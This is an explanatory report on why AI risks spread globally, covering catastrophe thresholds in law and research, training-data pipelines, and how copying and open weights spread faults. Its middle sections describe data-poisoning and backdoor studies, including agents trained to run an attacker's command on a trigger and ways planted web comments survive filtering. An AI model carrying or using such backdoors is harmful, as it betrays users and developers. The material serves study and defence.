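# Why AI risks can be global and catastrophic: data at scale, pervasive use and the comparison with earlier technologies

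## What makes a risk global and what makes it catastrophic

Many artificial intelligence (AI) products run on general-purpose AI models, which are trained on broad data, can do many kinds of task, and can each serve as the base for many products. A fairly small group of companies builds the most capable models, largely from material on the web, and people in much of the world use them. Many researchers and some legislators argue from this that harm from AI will tend to cross borders and could, at worst, be catastrophic. The argument makes two claims, one about how far harm spreads and one about how severe it gets, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

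### Reach and severity

Disaster researchers usually break risk into three parts. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations, define a *hazard* as a process or activity that may cause harm, *exposure* as the people and assets in its way, and *vulnerability* as the conditions that make them susceptible to it. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, point out that an earthquake would do little damage if everybody lived in tents, which would lower vulnerability, or built far from fault lines, which would lower exposure.

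With AI, the hazard may be a flaw in a model or a person who misuses one. Exposure extends to everyone who uses the model or depends on someone who does, wherever they are. Vulnerability depends on what users let the model do and whether they have kept another way of doing it. If one hospital uses a model to draft letters and another uses the same model to set drug doses, both are exposed to the same flaw, but the second is far more vulnerable to it.

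Stauffer and colleagues started from a United Nations list of 302 hazards and identified 10 that could escalate worldwide. The UN list does not seem to include AI hazards, so they added AI separately, alongside climate change, as a process that can create, modify or amplify other hazards.

Bostrom and Cirkovic describe the severity of a risk by its scope (how many it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Their chart has several grades of scope and intensity, but the grid below has only two of each and uses their examples.

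| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Genocide |
| **Worldwide** | Global warming by 0.001 °C | The Spanish flu pandemic |

A risk can be global without being catastrophic. Warming of 0.001 °C affects everyone on Earth, but nobody notices it. Similarly, a model that misspells one surname can have a billion users and still do little harm. Wide reach multiplies the harm each person suffers, so the total can stay small if that harm is close to zero. But small losses can also add up. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people lost $12.50, the total would be $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic on one of the scales below even though hardly anyone would have suffered much.

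Five terms in this field overlap, and writers do not always keep them apart:

- *Transboundary harm* is harm in a country other than the one where its cause lies. One border is enough, as with the fallout from Chernobyl. Such harm is often an *externality* too, meaning a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.
- A *global risk* is a risk whose harm could reach most regions of the world.
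- *Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system, such as finance, fails because its parts depend on one another. The system may be no bigger than one country's banks.
- A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of losses above some very high threshold, wherever they fall.
- An *existential risk*, for Bostrom and Cirkovic, threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality permanently and drastically. Nobody recovers from such an event, so nobody can learn from a first one.

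Even careful authors can classify a catastrophe as global because of its death toll rather than its geographic reach. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that a global catastrophe must be global in scale, yet their list of past ones includes the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Each devastated a single country but is listed because it killed more than 10 million people.

### Where catastrophe begins

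Some of the competing thresholds come from work on AI in particular. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used another in a Delphi study, where 272 experts rated risks in rounds, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Two American states have put thresholds into law, California in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026).

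| Source | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths count, 10,000 do not; vague in between | $10 trillion counts, $10 billion does not; vague in between | Serious damage on a global scale |
| Stauffer and colleagues | Loss of at least 10% of the world population | None | Or a change in humanity's future course; recovery possible |
| Grey and Segerie | About 10% of the world population affected | None | Geographically widespread; recovery possible |
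| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization |
| California's SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident; one of three kinds of conduct by a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

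The money column ranges from $1 billion to $10 trillion, a factor of 10,000. The people column has an even wider range, from 51 people dead or badly hurt to roughly 800 million dead.

COVID-19 is a good test case for these definitions. Stauffer and colleagues put its toll at 6 to 20 million deaths, which easily exceeds the Delphi study's threshold. Whether it meets Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition depends on the estimate, since 20 million is above their upper mark but 6 million falls in the range they deliberately left vague. Readers have since treated that range as a fixed threshold, and Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, already reports the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion and up. Stauffer and colleagues rule the pandemic out because a global catastrophe in their sense would be at least 100 times larger. They also call their 10% figure arbitrary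 and note that other researchers have proposed 25%. Grey and Segerie use the same 10% but apply it to people *affected*, so a pandemic that shut schools and workplaces around the world presumably meets their definition.

In a smaller event, an unsupervised AI system might attack a company's network and destroy $2 billion worth of property. California's law would count this as a catastrophe. The loss would also meet New York's monetary threshold but none of the others in the table, and Bostrom and Cirkovic exclude even losses of $10 billion.

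The two state laws set a low threshold for harm but cover a narrow range of conduct. They apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models above a set amount of training computation, and only to three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime, without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of the developer or user. These do not include a simple malfunction that affects many users at once. If a faulty model led a thousand clinics to give the same wrong treatment on the same day, far more than 50 people could die and the event would still, on a natural reading, fall outside the definition. Much of the argument about the global reach of AI concerns failures of this kind.

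Legislatures can also change these numbers easily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the New York threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that wording with California's.

The scale used by Saeri and colleagues covers deaths, financial losses and intangible harms together, but they concede that its anchors may not match, since a permanent authoritarian regime might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. The financial anchor also looks low, at $100,000 per death, where the figures in Bostrom and Cirkovic imply $1 million. So when their experts give 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, some experts may be picturing a very expensive accident and others a mass killing.

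### How a developer builds and delivers a general-purpose model

A developer begins with data such as text, computer code and images, much of it from the web. In the simplest form of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text and the model guesses the next word. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely, and repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody needs to label the text by hand, because the right word is already in it. The definition of a general-purpose model in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 51* calls this self-supervision at scale. Developers usually then train the model further to shape how it answers requests.

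A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, and can then correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and change it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

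Few people use a model directly. Other companies connect it to their own data and software and sell the result as a writing aid, a customer-service line or a tool for screening job applicants. Some products are *AI agents*, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using a browser, a terminal or other software. A person can depend on a model without knowing its name, with several companies between them and its developer.

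### Systemic risk in European law

Unlike the American laws, the EU AI Act sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products, so a defect in the model can reach all of those companies and users.

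Read literally, the "or" in the definition allows reach alone to establish a significant impact, without any particular level of injury, so the law combines the two dimensions that the grid above separates. Recital 110, a passage that explains the Act's purpose, gives as one example a chain reaction that affects an entire city or community. A risk can therefore be systemic in the legal sense without being global or meeting most of the thresholds for catastrophe.

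In practice the Act classifies models by how much computation was used to train them. It presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The American laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company may contest the Act's presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as presenting a systemic risk if its impact is equivalent.

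Computation is easy to measure but indicates harm only indirectly. The European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the Act's computation threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

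Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as well as its numerical threshold. In finance, they note, systemic risk has long meant losses that spread from one institution to the next until the system itself fails, and it arises from the connections between the parts. The AI Act defines it by the capabilities of a single advanced model. Such a rule may miss a small system deep inside critical infrastructure and cover a huge one that few institutions rely on. The Commission's power of designation only partly answers this objection, because the definition still ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. The financial meaning is more useful for an argument about failures that spread.

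Scholars who write about systemic risk from AI include a still wider range of harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on 86 documents selected from a search that found 1,781. It identifies 50 sources of risk and 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The taxonomy records the risks discussed in the literature without judging whether they are plausible, so it is not evidence that they will occur. The paper also found that systemic risks tend to be cumulative rather than sudden, whereas the California and New York statutes count only losses from a single incident. A slow loss of trust in public institutions would not qualify under those statutes, however severe it became.

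### The argument as a chain

The case that AI risks are global and could be catastrophic runs roughly as follows.

1. **Shared data.** Developers draw on overlapping material from the same web. A flaw in it can therefore enter many models, and so can *data poisoning*, the placing of material in training data in order to change how the resulting model behaves.
2. **Many copies.** Copying a trained model, or opening it to more users, costs far less than training it. One system ends up at work in a great many places.
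3. **Failures in common.** Users who rely on the same system, or on systems that err alike, form a *monoculture*. They are open to *correlated failure*: failures that occur together more often than chance would produce, because they share a cause.
4. **Spread through dependent systems.** Some components are a *single point of failure*, whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. Others start a *cascade*, in which one failure causes further failures down the line.
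5. **Weak national control.** A government can regulate companies and users on its own territory. It has much less power over a model that a foreign company runs, or over weights that people abroad have already downloaded.
6. **Large loss.** Enough people, or enough vital services, suffer badly enough at once to pass one of the thresholds for catastrophe.

Most of these steps concern exposure. They explain why a fault might reach many people in many countries, but not how it would affect them. A worldwide outage of a writing aid could satisfy the first five steps even if each user lost only an afternoon of work. The last step needs separate evidence about vulnerability: which tasks people have handed over to AI, and what they can fall back on.

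A large loss doesn't always require all six. Someone who uses one model to help make a dangerous pathogen doesn't need a monoculture or a cascade through software, because the pathogen spreads by itself.

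## How training on data from the whole web spreads local flaws

Suppose a small Irish newspaper wrongly reports that a local shopkeeper went to prison for fraud. A few years later, a bank clerk in Singapore asks a chatbot about him, and it repeats the mistake. For that to happen, the article has to get through a series of processing steps, several of which are meant to remove text. Plenty of other material gets through the same steps.

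### From a web page to an answer abroad

Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three openly published training collections. Commercial developers disclose much less, so outsiders can't tell how far their collections overlap. Where collections overlap, one bad page can cause the same error in competing models.

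A web crawl collects almost anything public, including articles and the readers' comments under them, state propaganda, family photographs and home addresses. It misses the contents of some sites because they block crawlers.

Software then pulls the plain text out of each page, and filters discard most of it. Graf and colleagues measured these losses for the public comments that strangers can leave on other people's pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When they simulated replacing the existing comments with test text, 71.9% of the test text survived extraction. Rule-based checks for things like length and repetition then kept 28.8% of the pages, a filter for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% overall. The chance that a crawled page has comments that survive both extraction and filtering is therefore 0.034 × 0.719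 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

At 0.13% of Common Crawl, this is a larger share of documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). Advertisements were much less effective in the same study, because Common Crawl saves a page before its ads load.

Filters also introduce flaws. Developers often train a quality filter to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia or teaching material, so the filter tends to remove text about whatever those sources neglect. If the newspaper had published in Portuguese, the English filter would have removed the article and spared the shopkeeper, but it would also have removed everything accurate about his town. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in the training data. People far from the developer are therefore affected by what its data leaves out as well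 as by the errors it contains.

The surviving text goes into pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next word. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's answers, can add new flaws. These can come from the people who write its examples or from *distillation*, which trains a model on another model's outputs and can pass on that other model's mistakes. Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, so the Irish article could reach a user in Singapore even if it had never entered the training data.

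### Why useful and dangerous knowledge arrive together

Developers collect so much text because more of it improves a model's predictions, and the improvement is regular enough to write down. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

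- *L* is the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Lower is better.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Language is never fully predictable: many words could follow "She opened the".
- *A/N^a* is the extra loss from using a finite model, where *N* is the number of weights.
- *B/D^b* is the extra loss from using finite data, where *D* is the number of training tokens.

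The other letters are constants, which the researchers estimated from their runs as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the last two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, and the total loss is about 1.94. Doubling the text multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, which lowers the total loss by only about 0.03. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants, so the exact values are not very reliable, but returns diminish under either fit.

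*D* counts tokens regardless of their subject, so the formula can't explain which abilities a model gains, but the training task explains this better. A model predicts the next word of a chemistry paper more accurately if its weights capture some chemistry. The same is true of court rulings, computer code and reports on malware, and training rewards accurate predictions equally for all of them.

The same knowledge is often both useful and dangerous. Knowing how a pesticide affects the nervous system can help a doctor treat a poisoned farm worker, but it can also help someone who wants to poison people. A developer who trains a model on broad data and wants only the first use has to change either the data or the finished model.

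The volume of web text, however, explains only part of what current models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each answer. In one post-training technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics or coding, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This could make a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities without any additional web text.

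### How few planted documents it takes

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to plant text in future training data. Researchers used to estimate how much text an attacker would need as a percentage of the training set, typically 0.1%. This made attacks on large models look hard, since 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through otherwise clean data. The documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor they chose was mild. It made the model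 produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in all, including repeat runs and some runs with different amounts of clean data.

A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
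| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Roughly one token in | 29,000 | 619,000 |

(The paper's abstract puts the smallest dataset at 6 billion tokens, but its rule of 20 tokens per weight gives 12 billion, and only that fits its own figure of 0.0035%.)

If the attack depended on the share of poisoned documents in the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so extra clean text doesn't contradict the association the model has learned. This can't be the full explanation, though, because a second backdoor, which switched the model's language, gradually weakened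 when the team continued training on clean text alone.

A bigger crawl gives attackers more places to publish without raising the number of documents they need. Those documents still have to pass the filters. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, getting 250 documents through would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. That is a large spam campaign, but the researchers think automation makes it feasible. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed planted text designed to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

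### Whether the effect survives to the finished product

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a more dangerous behavior. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that could run commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued it and scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks, so standard capability tests would have missed the backdoor.

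The 92.7% figure overstates how often a single attempt succeeds. A prompt counted as a success if the agent went wrong in at least one of 32 attempts, so an agent that misbehaved on one attempt in ten would score about 97%. Hu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a widely used agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, but the figure still doesn't show how reliably an attack works.

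Success also depended heavily on the trigger. The high figure came from using ordinary-looking text in the user's own request as the trigger. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it, success fell to 10.5%.

This attack also took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate a 0.0005% share with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is roughly half a million. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A near-constant number of documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few to attack an agent reliably.

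The evidence on model size is mixed too. In the agent study, success with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Graf and colleagues studied a milder influence, a preference for one company over its rival, and found that less of it survived post-training in their largest model than in their smallest. Poisoned text shifted the smallest model (65 million weights) by 18.6 percentage points and the largest (1.3 billion) by 19.0, but after post-training 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Perhaps post-training, which consists largely of ordinary tasks and conversations, counteracts a slant in ordinary answers but seldom affects a behavior that needs an unusual trigger. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

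Neither backdoor study shows that a frontier model in use has been, or could be, compromised like this. Hu and colleagues point out that such models are orders of magnitude larger than 4 billion weights. Many developers also now add a middle stage of training on higher-quality data, and its effect on poisoning is unknown. Both teams planted simple behaviors, but an attacker might prefer a subtler one, such as a habit of writing insecure code that varies with each project. It is not yet known whether pre-training data can plant that kind of behavior durably.

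### The dispute over the Pravda network

At least one real campaign appears to target chatbots, though it relies on volume rather than hidden triggers. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts it at 150 sites that mostly collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024.

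The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found the sites so hard for people to use that it suspected they were aimed at the large language models (LLMs) that power chatbots. It named the tactic "LLM grooming".

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, that the tactic was working. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers.

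Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure and explained it differently. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

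Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which prompts produced the 34 citations. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from similarly narrow ones that the researchers wrote. The prompts about well-known, widely debunked claims produced none, though the network's sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions if it had shaped the models broadly. The researchers conclude that the chatbots ran into *data voids*, topics on which reputable sources have published little, and used whatever they could find. They also fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

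Their own study is small, as they acknowledge. They can't rule out that someone fills data voids on purpose, but they think a network doing so would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates everything.

Later audits fit the idea that gaps in coverage matter, and show how bad answers can be within them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because mainstream coverage was thin. About seven in ten answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the topics were chosen to be hard and "contested" is a looser standard than "false".

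InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos, which analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a different Russian organization, which is under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, and 52% rebutted them.

Much of the argument conflates two ways propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers, web search and training data, which need separate evidence. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has probably just found the page through a web search, so the citation is not evidence about its training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines the training route. Its audit found material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a common source of training data, and further signs that models had absorbed it. But no audit cited here isolates how much this material changes models' answers. Asking the same questions with web search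 switched off would help, since a model could then repeat only what it learned in training.

The gap explanation is still worrying, because a falsehood that is drowned out in a country with a large press can go unanswered in one where few outlets cover the subject, and the same chatbot serves both. Web text can also be skewed without anyone deliberately flooding it with falsehoods. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built for European languages, notes that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some topics. Russian-language web text on those topics therefore leans toward the official position, and models trained on it abroad can pick up the same bias.

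Estimates of the total exposure are still rough. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the number of Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine in the EU at 500,000 or more each month. The calculation multiplies survey figures on who uses chatbots for news by population, then applies the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches and further assumed shares. An error in any of these figures carries through to the total.

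### Personal data in the weights

Accurate personal information can travel as far as the false report the Irish shopkeeper had to deal with, because models sometimes *memorize* parts of their training data. A model that has seen a distinctive passage often enough may recite it by predicting every next word correctly, even though training doesn't file documents away in the model. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) count a passage as extractable if the model, given the words that came before it in the training data, continues with the passage exactly. They found more extractable text when the model was larger, the passage had more duplicates in the training data, or the prompt was longer.

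*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) examined 1,800 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2 that were suspected of reproducing training text, and confirmed that about 600 did. One contained a person's name, address and telephone number. Someone who posts such details on a local club's page doesn't expect a stranger on another continent to get them from a piece of software, perhaps after the club has taken the page down.

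Privacy law gives people rights over data like this, but those rights can be hard to enforce. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool that searches them. The case involves a database rather than memorization by a model, but it shows what a country can do after a foreign company has copied its residents' data. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million when the company did not comply. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. The authority said that Clearview did not seem to have changed its conduct after earlier fines, and that it would investigate whether the directors were personally liable. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

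Clearview challenged the British regulator's fine of £7.5 million, and in 2023 a tribunal overturned it, holding that British data protection law did not cover the company's work for foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. After more than three years, the case had settled little beyond jurisdiction. Legal action achieved more in the United States, the company's home country, where Clearview agreed in a 2022 settlement under an Illinois privacy law not to offer its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the country.

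OpenAI's dispute with Italy went differently at first, because OpenAI wanted Italian users. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer notices and a way to object to personal data being used for training. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The authority referred any continuing violations to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters in Dublin. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

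Italy got changes to the product within weeks because the company wanted to do business there. That is more than any European regulator seems to have got from Clearview. But Italy had no comparable way to get Italians' data out of a model already trained, and developers have no cheap and reliable method for that either. They can block certain outputs, or remove the data from the training set and train again.

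### What developers can keep out

Removing data before training is easier than removing its effects afterwards. Developers filter their collections for harmful content, private information and, increasingly, specific dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models had much less knowledge of the subject, even after considerable further training on such text, and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering doesn't prevent an agent that can look the information up from using it.

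*TildeOpen LLM* describes a propaganda filter that excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and screens Russian-language text on sensitive topics. A domain list catches only sources that someone has already identified. The Pravda network mostly repeats other outlets, so many of its claims will also appear on unlisted sites.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, works well against memorization. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once, so removing the extra copies greatly reduces memorization. Deduplication is much weaker against planted text. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their simulation, just as much of the test material got through, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

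Provenance records, which show where each piece of text came from and when, would help with what the other two miss. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page over time to spot sudden additions. If a source later turns out to be hostile, a developer can also use these records to find which models were trained on it.

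Hu and colleagues doubt that any filter will be good enough on its own, because a few missed documents may be enough to corrupt a model, and the ones in their study read like ordinary prose. For agents, they recommend checking commands before they run, which works whether the bad instruction came from training data or from a web page the agent has just opened. Chatbots need a similar safeguard, because a propaganda site excluded from training can still influence their answers if it appears in their search results.

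## How copying puts one system in use everywhere

Whatever a model learns in training, good or bad, is stored in its weights. Copies of the weights are identical unless someone deliberately changes them, so a fault in one copy is present in all the others. Cars, by contrast, can vary between batches, since a manufacturer may fit faulty brakes to one batch and sound brakes to the next.

### What another copy costs

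A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a copy in about 19 minutes, and nobody has to repeat the training.

The real expense is running the copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token, and running the model takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes. With *N* weights, *D* training tokens and *T* tokens in one exchange with a user, the ratio of the two costs is

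training / one exchange = 6ND / 2NT = 3D / T

The size of the model cancels out of the ratio. Training a model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 billion times as much computation as an exchange of 500 tokens. Many recent models write long working notes before they answer. If that raises the exchange to 5,000 tokens, the ratio is still about 840 million.

A popular service can use more computation running a model than was used to train it. If 800 million people each had ten short exchanges a week, it would take a little over seven days for them to use as much computation as the training run did. The supply of chips and electricity therefore limits how fast a model can spread, but each new user needs only a small share of a data center, which can be in another country.

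### Hosted services and downloaded weights

The two ways of delivering a model differ most when something goes wrong.

| | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The company that hosts it | Anyone with a copy |
| How a repair reaches users | Automatically | Each holder has to install it |
| How a bad update reaches users | Automatically | Only if the holder installs it |
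| Whether the developer can stop its use | Yes, if it is the host | No |
| Who can watch for misuse | The host | Possibly nobody |

Besides keeping a copy that the developer can't recall, a holder can train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Downloaded weights have the advantage in the third row. Nobody can push a faulty update onto a hospital that runs its own copy, and an outage at the developer doesn't stop that copy from working.

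Companies often build on downloaded models in countries where the models' developers have no presence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian firm that uses an American open-weight model to build a medical chatbot, which gives out wrong health information. The firm's liability is relatively clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is also liable. Even if a court held the developer liable, the developer could not correct the firm's chatbot.

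How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that is roughly right, a developer that offers a risky capability only through a hosted service may have only months before people can download something similar. But the estimate is an average over general tests, and the gap could be quite different for a specific skill such as finding software vulnerabilities.

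### Availability, use and dependence

The claim that AI is "everywhere" can mean at least three things: that a model is *available* to people, that they *use* it, or that they *depend* on it and would struggle without it. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe is only using it, while a pharmacy that has stopped checking drug interactions any other way depends on it.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. Their figure was probably already low, because ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 800 million that October, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

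Use is also very uneven across countries. In some, more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues think the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A fault in a popular chatbot could therefore reach people in almost every country but affect a far larger share of the population in some than in others.

Business use is harder to measure because surveys define it differently. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. In this figure, a firm whose marketing team drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that lets a model settle claims.

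Figures on dependence are much scarcer. For emotional dependence, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This report has no comparable worldwide figure for hospitals, banks or public offices that could no longer work normally without a particular model. The argument that slow adoption limits the danger from AI is mostly about this second kind of dependence, so a count of weekly users doesn't refute it.

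### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, half as many again as ChatGPT had in October 2025, and a fault affects one user in a million each week. The expected number of people affected is

1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200 a week

That makes about 62,000 incidents a year, though the number of people affected may be lower because some may be affected more than once. In a service with 10,000 users, the same fault would cause, on average, one incident about every two years.

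Such a fault is hard to find before release. If a developer tests a model on *n* users for a week and each has a chance *p* of encountering the fault, the probability that nobody encounters it is (1 − p)^n. With 100,000 users and a one-in-a-million fault, that probability is about 90%. The developer would need roughly 3 million users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and someone would still have to recognize it.

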